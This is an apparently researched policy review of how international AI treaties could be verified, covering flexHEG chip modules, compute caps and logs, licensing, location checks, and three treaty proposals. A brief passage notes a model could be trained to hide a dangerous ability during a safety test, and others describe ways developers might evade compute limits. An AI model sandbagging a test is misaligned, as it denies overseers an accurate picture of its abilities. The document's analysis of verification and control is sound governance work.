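4. After about 15 days, each chip has performed about 10²¹ operations and the logs add up to 10²⁵. The guarantee processors block further training of these weights.
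5. The developer runs the agreed test on the same hardware. The guarantee processors confirm that the model under test is the one from the training run and that nobody has altered the test. They then sign a certificate with the result, pass or fail, and nothing else.
6. If the model passes, the guarantee processors accept the certificate and training continues. If it fails, the weights stay blocked, and the developer has to go back to an earlier snapshot and train differently.

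The log has to list each chip's operations separately because chips pass results back and forth. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only running totals, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

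A developer could try to reset the operation count by stopping one run, relabelling its results as ordinary training data and feeding them into another run. Petrie and Aarne propose that auditors vouch for outside data, or that developers wait months before using it. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, they estimate that reaching 10²⁷ this way would take at least 30 months.

The safety test is the weakest step. A developer could train a model to hide a dangerous ability during the test, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. The log also leaves out work that did not feed into the final model. Unless the rule also caps the number of attempts, a developer could train many variants from a snapshot just below the limit and keep whichever one passes.

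### How the design does on each requirement

Each match that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse make between a requirement and a feature of flexHEG depends on an assumption:

| Requirement | What provides it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | The interlock blocks forbidden work, and the case disables a chip if someone opens it | Nearly all the relevant chips have the module, and defeating the cases is too slow or expensive to do in bulk |
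| Adaptability | Signed updates change the rules on chips already in use | States can agree on the new rule, and the module is able to check it |
| Privacy | Checks happen next to the chip, and only the verdict leaves | The rule is precise enough for a computer to apply |
| Multilateral participation | The design is public, and a quorum of states must sign each update | The factory builds what the design specifies, and each state can confirm this |

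Only the blocking version provides anticipation in the full sense, and Petrie and colleagues treat blocking as optional. A module set up only for verification produces evidence that the owner can show to others, but a government that wants to break the rules can stop showing it.

The rules can be updated quickly by treaty standards. Each version expires after a limited period, for example three months, and the chip then stops working until its owner installs a current one. The owner can bring in the update by any channel, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Over three months, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.3 at the slow rate in Barnett's estimates and 2.8 at the fast rate, so a threshold updated that often could stay fairly accurate.

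Government approval would be the slow part of updating the rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every approving state has to sign a new rule, but a majority can extend the old one, so a single refusal doesn't shut down the world's chips. The most risk-tolerant government therefore decides how strict the rules get. States also can't use signed updates to settle which chips must carry the module, so they would have to keep negotiating that as chips improve.

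The assumption that the factory can be trusted may be one of the easier ones to meet. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, resident observers from each bloc, and detailed testing of one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this sampling would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, rising to 95 per cent for 3,000 devices. The sampling is therefore useful against a state that needs thousands of unrestricted chips to train a model. But a spy who wants to steal a finished model may need only one compromised device, and the sampling would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time.

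### Cost, speed and time

Engineers could retrofit the module to existing chips or build it into new ones.

| | Retrofitted | Built in |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A new network card or plug-in device, with a case around existing hardware | On the AI chip or its circuit board |
| Help needed from the chip's manufacturer | Some | A great deal |
| Security | Easier to separate from the chip | Harder to separate, and with better access to data |
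| Petrie and Aarne's estimate of the time needed | 2–4 years, if it fits easily into current systems | 3.7–7.9 years |

Once a manufacturer begins serious work on the built-in version, the estimate is one to four years to add the module to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in leading AI development. If a manufacturer had begun in December 2026, the change would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne's own goal was large-scale deployment by 2027.

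They estimate that a development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work, or more if the rules are sophisticated. The programme would be cheap for a technology that governments might rely on to prevent a catastrophe, and would cost a small fraction of what one large data centre does.

The effect on performance is less certain. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take about 0.5 per cent of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network, 3 per cent for direct links between chips, and 11 per cent for traffic to the chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid measured 10 to 13 per cent for direct links on newer chips, so the 3 per cent estimate looks optimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor as an open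 engineering question. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept 1 to 2 per cent in extra costs, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent only with support from top leaders.

### Four objections

Millions of AI chips already exist without the module. Aarne and Petrie would take a census of them, recall and retrofit some, and send inspectors to make sure nobody gathers the rest into large clusters. They would probably exempt gaming cards, because they think a state buying enough of them to matter would attract attention. They also expect unmodified chips to matter less as leading models need more compute.

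That last point is doubtful, because a model does not have to be the best to be dangerous. Even at the slow rate, the compute needed to match today's leading models will fall almost 60-fold in 3.7 years, so a modest stock of old chips would then be enough. Aarne and Petrie reply that whoever has the most compute will have still better AI and can use it for defence. This might work against cyberattacks, but it is risky to assume that defence will keep up with every kind of attack.

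Rules about behaviour are also much harder to write than rules about quantity. A module can count operations, but it can't detect whether someone searching software for weaknesses means to repair or exploit them, because the computation is the same. Checking anything much more complex than a count may require a record of the whole calculation, and for 100,000 chips that record would grow by about a gigabyte every second. A developer could also stay under a size limit by training several smaller models and combining them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the modules block a few clearly dangerous kinds of training and that states share test results for everything else.

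This is a retreat from Dalrymple's original idea, which offered more privacy. Dalrymple wanted chips that enforced the rules by themselves, sent no reports to anyone and needed no register of owners, with permanent limits on what future rules could demand. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that at least the first versions of flexHEG could not work this way, because some rules need human judgement, untested cases need inspections, and inspectors need to know where the chips are.

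A single flaw could affect every chip. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way to free its own chips from the rules, then refuses to sign the repair or any other change, so that it alone is not bound by the limits. They admit that this possibility alone might make important governments reject the blocking version. One protection is to give each device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their results differ. That guards against a weakness planted by one side, but not against a mistake in the specification that both sides followed.

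Modules that only verify also reduce the danger because a state that discovers cheating can resume its own development at once, without first breaking the locks on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. In their simple model, two blocs stick to an agreement if they see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, value winning about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and give whoever defects first at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. The margin looks thin, because if defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01, compared with 1 for staying in. At these values the agreement holds only if the blocs consider a catastrophe worse than losing, as they presumably would.

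The last objection is that whoever can stop a chip has power over its owner. The owner could block a stop signal from reaching the chip, so the usual proposal is offline licensing. The chip needs a signed licence that expires, and the authority stops the chip by declining to issue another. One version described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such licences, along with built-in caps on operations, to enforce a worldwide pause on large training runs.

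A government that controlled the licences could use them in a trade dispute or against a domestic opponent. Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip should accept a licence from any one of several governments, so that it would stop only if all of them refused. They also describe a baseline that nobody could revoke, which would always permit small clusters and approved models. But nobody could reliably repair a loophole in that baseline, because owners could decline the fix.

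### China's complaint about Nvidia

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and to claims by American experts that Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. Its announcement included no technical evidence of a backdoor.

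In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have them. He argued that kill switches would help hackers and hostile governments, and cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s scheme to give the American government access to encrypted phone calls. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the scheme failed.

FlexHEG addresses China's fear of a secret function under American control, because the design would be public and several states would hold the keys. Reber's main point still applies, because a built-in way to stop chips is a target for attackers however many governments approve of it. The dispute also suggests that if the United States first requires such features only on chips it sells abroad, China will find it harder to believe that a later version is neutral.

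### How far the technology has come

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make the US government require location checks on exported advanced AI chips. The act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026 and was still a bill that September, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

Location checks are the most advanced of the new mechanisms. Engineers have made a basic version work on H100s, which times a chip's replies to a trusted server. Despite its stand on kill switches, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such software, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An attacker who took control of the servers could falsify the results. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the chip could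 also measure its own distance from a server, so that it could prove it is in a permitted country without revealing where.

A location check only reports where a chip is, so it is a long way from a module that supervises training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspections, export controls, rough monitoring of power use |
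| Near term, with engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registers, licences that use security features in current chips |
| Needs research and development | FlexHEG, counting operations on the chip, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

The mechanisms that would help a treaty most are among the least ready. Part of the assessment is out of date, though. It lists the lack of protected computing across several chips as a central limitation, which Nvidia's newer systems have begun to address. Other pieces also have prototypes. One measures a chip's power use in fine detail, and another tests a model while keeping the test secret from the developer and the model secret from the tester. Nobody has yet shown the interlock, the case and the automated rule checks working together on a large training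 run.

### Equipment outside the chip

The Oxford plan, with its traffic recorders and shared data centre, could give states much of the same evidence sooner and without changing the chip. The retrofitted flexHEG is similar to those recorders, since it would sit in the network card and have access to much the same traffic.

A recorder can't stop a developer from exceeding the limit. In the example of the 10,000 H100s, if inspectors checked the records once a week, the developer could go almost 50 per cent over the limit before they noticed, and someone would then have to cut the power. This is tolerable if the limit has a safety margin, but not if exceeding it even slightly could be disastrous.

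Unlike a recorder installed in a data centre, FlexHEG would also continue to restrict a chip after it was smuggled out. The modules could encrypt a finished model so that it runs only on other chips with modules and only with its safeguards switched on. If this worked, trained models would be much harder to copy and spread.

Both approaches still need inspectors. Aarne and Petrie want a register of chips, random checks for tampering, cameras in data centres and an explanation for any period when a chip was switched off. Inspectors would still have to visit under flexHEG, but they would have less to judge because the module would already have checked the computation.

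The two approaches can also start together, with recorders and inspectors covering existing data centres while engineers develop the module. Aarne and Petrie point out that even a few flexHEG chips would be useful, because states could reserve them for safety tests on finished models and get results that both sides trust.

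## Where the requirements conflict, and how three proposals settle it

A verification regime that better meets one requirement often meets another less well, though better equipment makes it easier to meet several at once. The best-studied conflict is between detecting violations and protecting secrets. This conflict has prevented many arms agreements that would have benefited both sides.

### How inspectors can see too little or too much

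Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this conflict with a model of two states. One could secretly arm, and the other watches it. In each period an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, monitoring still exposes it with probability τ. Success soon becomes obvious, so the cheat loses the rewards of the agreement in both cases. Let S be the value of those rewards, G the gain from having the new weapons and k the cost of the attempt. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, cheating does not pay as long as

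[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Others have to watch a state more closely if it can arm faster. For example, with the invented values S = 5, G = 20 and k = 0.5, τ has to be at least 22 per cent if an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and at least 62 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent.

Openness also has an upper limit, because inspectors learn things that would help in a war. Beyond that limit, the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the limit is 50 per cent in the example, an agreement is possible with the slower state but not with the faster one. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

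Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it expected the United States to use the inspections in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments therefore never became confident that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which spies could count, but not their armies or air forces. Checking limits on those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses.

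### Where AI training falls

Later research on weapons with civilian counterparts found that two features of a technology make this trade-off better or worse. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology will also see much that they don't need to inspect.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
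|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: several agreements | Warships: limits that states checked without inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: repeated talks, no agreement |

In this comparison, the researchers group AI with the anti-satellite weapons and expect efforts to control it to fail. They suggest rules on how states behave with AI instead of limits on what AI they have. This would mean giving up anticipation because, as they acknowledge, states could then respond only after the damage.

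Large training runs are a better candidate for control than military AI in general, because inspectors can check that a run stays under a size cap without knowing what it is for. But businesses and armed forces also use the chips that do this training, so an inspector who examines the chips could learn a lot about both.

A technology can also become easier to control. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown much larger. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the first limits on missiles followed. Governments could deliberately separate AI training from other computing, for example by slowing the connections between chips so that the chips can run finished models but not train large new ones.

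Privacy techniques would reduce how much inspectors must learn to get an answer, although AI would remain just as widespread. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this reduction raises the upper limit on monitoring. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one such arrangement, similar to the Oxford plan, that could distinguish training from the use of approved models. Even with these techniques, Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

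### Early blocking, false alarms and national control

A regime that blocks training runs early has to act on incomplete evidence. Suppose one run in a thousand breaks the rules, and a warning system flags 90 per cent of forbidden runs and 1 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it will flag about 11, and ten of those will be lawful. That many false alarms is acceptable if a flag leads to a question, but much less so if it automatically stops the chips.

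A government will therefore want its own officials to decide whether an alarm is real, and that takes time. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the Plan A proposal, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect it too. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a panel of experts, who often disagree.

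A compromise would be an automatic stop that lapses after a few days unless inspectors confirm the finding. A false alarm would then halt a developer's work for days instead of months, but the inspectors would need access almost immediately.

### Quick updates and the consent of many states

A regime can update its rules quickly if few people have to agree, but then some members will have to obey rules they opposed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, openly chooses speed in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The head of a new agency could change the compute thresholds at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member executive council approved it.

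Council members would have 24 hours to reach consensus, after which a majority of those present and voting would decide. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The United States and China would have permanent seats but no veto.

This is far faster than the 20 months it took to add Novichok agents to the chemical weapons lists. But it also means six governments could outlaw a training run that an American or Chinese company had already begun, even if the United States and China both voted against the change. MIRI concedes in its notes that states may not want to give an international body so much authority, and suggests using different procedures for different rules, depending on how much a change would matter and how urgent it might be.

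### Protecting secrets and finding every chip

Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on making it into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Making the weapons is a small, quick activity that could happen on many military bases, so inspectors would need to enter all of them.

The search for chips also becomes more intrusive as the permitted cluster gets smaller. Sixteen chips fit in a room at an army base or an intelligence agency. To rule out clusters of that size, inspectors would have to visit the places where governments keep their most important secrets, even if they learned nothing about what the declared chips were computing.

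A complete register of chips would also show other states where to strike. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to run its enrichment centrifuges at only two sites, Natanz and Fordow. Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. MIRI's notes list this vulnerability as an advantage of gathering dangerous equipment in a few places, since other states can destroy it if the owner breaks out of the agreement. The owner may see it as a reason not to sign. Cryptography can hide what the chips are computing, but inspectors still have to know which buildings to visit.

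### Devices that can change and devices that are secure

Monitoring devices need updates when the rules change, but attackers can use updates to install malicious code. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden such code in updates to SolarWinds' network software. The updates carried the company's valid digital signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. Requiring signatures from several states would make such an attack harder, but it would not help if the malicious code was already in the update when they all signed it.

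Engineers could keep malicious code out of updates by making the device's program permanent and letting updates change only a few numbers, such as the compute threshold. The device could also reject values outside an agreed range. But the parties could not repair a flaw in the program or add a new kind of check without replacing the device.

Simple recorders with a permanent program look like the better choice for a regime that has to begin soon, because inspectors can examine them thoroughly and replace them every few years. Replacing a function built into millions of AI chips would be much harder, so those chips need an update system despite the risk.

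### More members and fewer leaks

In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. West Germany accepted inspections anyway, partly because they would show Moscow that it was not building a bomb and so give Moscow less reason to attack. The inspectors could learn about its nuclear industry but little about the rest of its economy or its army. Inspectors in AI data centres could learn more about a country's economy and army, so a government that admits them takes a greater risk.

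Each member with access to the evidence is another possible source of leaks. If each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is 2 per cent with two members, 14 per cent with 15 and 63 per cent with 100.

MIRI's draft limits this risk by keeping information about declared training runs inside the agency. If a run breaks the treaty, however, every member receives enough information to judge the violation for itself. That makes a false accusation harder, but it could also give every member details of the most dangerous runs. Showing the evidence only to a jury of a few members, chosen by both sides, would expose those details to fewer governments, but the other members would have less reason to believe the verdict.

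### Three complete proposals

Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 settle these conflicts differently.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | A ceiling on AI capability that rises over time | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and reports from 10²² | Compulsory audits above a compute threshold |
| Inspectors | Auditors from the other country | Staff of a new international agency | A network of AI safety institutes |
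| Who can act when risks change | The American and Chinese governments, by negotiation | The agency's head, then its council | The institutes, which can pause development |
| Participants | The United States and China, with other states as observers | All states that wish to join | States, working through the institutes |

### Plan A: openness between two rivals

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's recommendation for the United States, written as a story that runs to 2040. In Gan's summary, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Until the pause, both countries raise the capability ceiling at the same rate, and existing companies keep training models.

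Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips and move those to licensed data centres, where each country could audit the other's. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

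The plan gives up a good deal of privacy to achieve this. AI research becomes public, so experts everywhere can spot dangerous methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the aim as learning what is scary and then stopping it. Customers would also lose privacy. According to the critique, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run AI for consumers with a guarantee that nobody keeps their conversations, while up to 100 billion could do so without one. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share were protected.

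The critique's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. Each country could destroy the other's computing capacity but would lose its own by doing so, and the plan gives them no way to decide what to ban before either resorts to that. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

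The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better arrangement if someone proposed one. The author also argued that, even without one, open research and a mutual threat would be a big improvement over the present situation. That may be true, but it doesn't address the critic's point that governments will hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to a rival without knowing how disputes will end.

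The plan also lets computing capacity keep growing while the two countries hold back AI development. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder", because developers could quickly switch the extra chips to AI research if the agreement collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version that mainly limits compute. The response window in Gan's model would then also shrink more slowly, and the agreement would be easier to enforce.

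Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, without waiting for a treaty, and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too.

### MIRI's draft: stop first, permit later

MIRI's draft puts anticipation ahead of the other requirements. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how close AI is to that capability, the draft also bans the steps towards it, including some research.

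Developers could train models with up to 10²² operations freely. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to send the agency their training code, give its staff supervised access to the data and hand over copies of the model on request. The agency would have 30 days to object, which it could extend. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal without a special exemption. The limit for training an existing model further would be 10²³, because many powerful models are already public and nobody can recall them.

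States would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, which inspectors would monitor with cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were being used for forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This reverses the usual burden of proof, so AI work would stop when monitoring failed instead of continuing unseen.

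MIRI chose physical centralisation because the security features in today's chips are too weak. Its notes cite an estimate that features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Chip owners could keep ownership and use their chips remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

The draft is open to all states, and members would deny AI chips to those that don't join. Aaron Scher of MIRI writes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that this is because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people worldwide.

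An obvious objection is that governments will not agree to anything like this. Center for American Progress (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." MIRI answers that the draft shows what governments could do once they recognised the danger, and does not predict that they will. Its notes also offer weaker versions. In one, the agency sets the limits and states arrange their own verification. In another, the United States and China begin without other countries. Bessent's remark describes the assurance dilemma, so good verification would at least address his reason for not pausing.

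### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: keep going unless an audit fails

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic treaty that would let development above the compute threshold continue under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and how the developer guards against theft and manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

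This proposal ranks adaptability and practicality above early blocking. Governments could adopt some measures immediately and change others as research improves, and they already have institutes to build on. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not China, so the network would need a Chinese partner before it could do much about the assurance dilemma.

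The most damaging objection is that auditors can't yet tell whether a model is safe. A small change to the wording of a test can greatly change the result, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. Britain's institute says its own evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. High scores are also hard to interpret. Righetti, whom the review discusses, points out that a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. A developer could use these uncertainties to dispute any order to pause.

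Scholefield and colleagues accept that the science of evaluation is immature. Their treaty covers security and management as well as model tests, and it can add better tests as researchers develop them. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps beginners with the steps towards a biological weapon. Until such tests exist, the treaty would work better against careless developers than against models with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

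### A discovery that cuts the compute tenfold

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations, and someone finds a way to do it with 10²⁵. Satellites and power meters would not detect the discovery, because the chips and buildings would not change. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, which draws well below the 10 MW that satellites can reliably detect, could now train the model in five months instead of four years.

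Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, whether auditors must examine the dangerous run depends on the compute threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, as in Biden's executive order, the new method would put the run far below it, and auditors would not have to examine it. At 10²⁵, the EU's figure, the run would only just qualify, and a small further improvement would bring it below the threshold. The institutes could pause projects they were already auditing, but they might hear of the discovery only from a developer or a published paper.

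Changing the threshold would probably take longest under this treaty. If members reviewed it once a year, as one earlier proposal suggests, an average of six months would pass between a discovery and the next review. In that time a site with 10,000 H100s could train 12 of the dangerous models, one after another. Auditors see only projects above the threshold, so the treaty would expose few secrets, but auditors could also miss these training runs.

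MIRI's draft would work better at first. A run of 10²⁵ operations would still be ten times over the limit, and 16 unmonitored H100s would need about 20 years to complete it. The agency might find the new method in the code that developers submit, although the restrictions on research would give whoever discovered it a reason to hide it or to use only small runs. The agency's head could lower the limits the same day.

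Enforcing the lower limits would be much harder. To restore the old safety margin, the agency would also have to cut the permitted cluster size tenfold, from 16 chips to one or two. MIRI expects clusters below 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find. After a second tenfold discovery, 16 chips could train the dangerous model in two years. The agency's staff would also know the method. If a run that used it broke the treaty, they might have to reveal enough for every member to learn it.

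Under Plan A, the two governments would probably learn of the discovery soonest, since research would be public and each country would audit the other's data centres. They could ban the method in a day or argue about it for months, but by the time they decided, everyone would know how it worked, including anyone running a secret project.

That matters because the scenario allows for a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute. If a tenfold saving in compute has the same effect as ten times as many chips, the project would advance about 3.2 times as fast. The decade it needs would then shrink to roughly three years, which is shorter than the plan's five-year pause.

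Defenders of the plan think such a discovery is unlikely. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that sudden leaps seem to be rare if they have to work with far less compute than leading models. The plan also tries to slow progress in algorithms and rely more on additional chips, so that a secret project has less to copy.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic wanted to go further than the plan and restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearance, with the United States and China each placing officials in the other's laboratories. One of the plan's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still learn of any breakthrough, and each could then use it without the other knowing.
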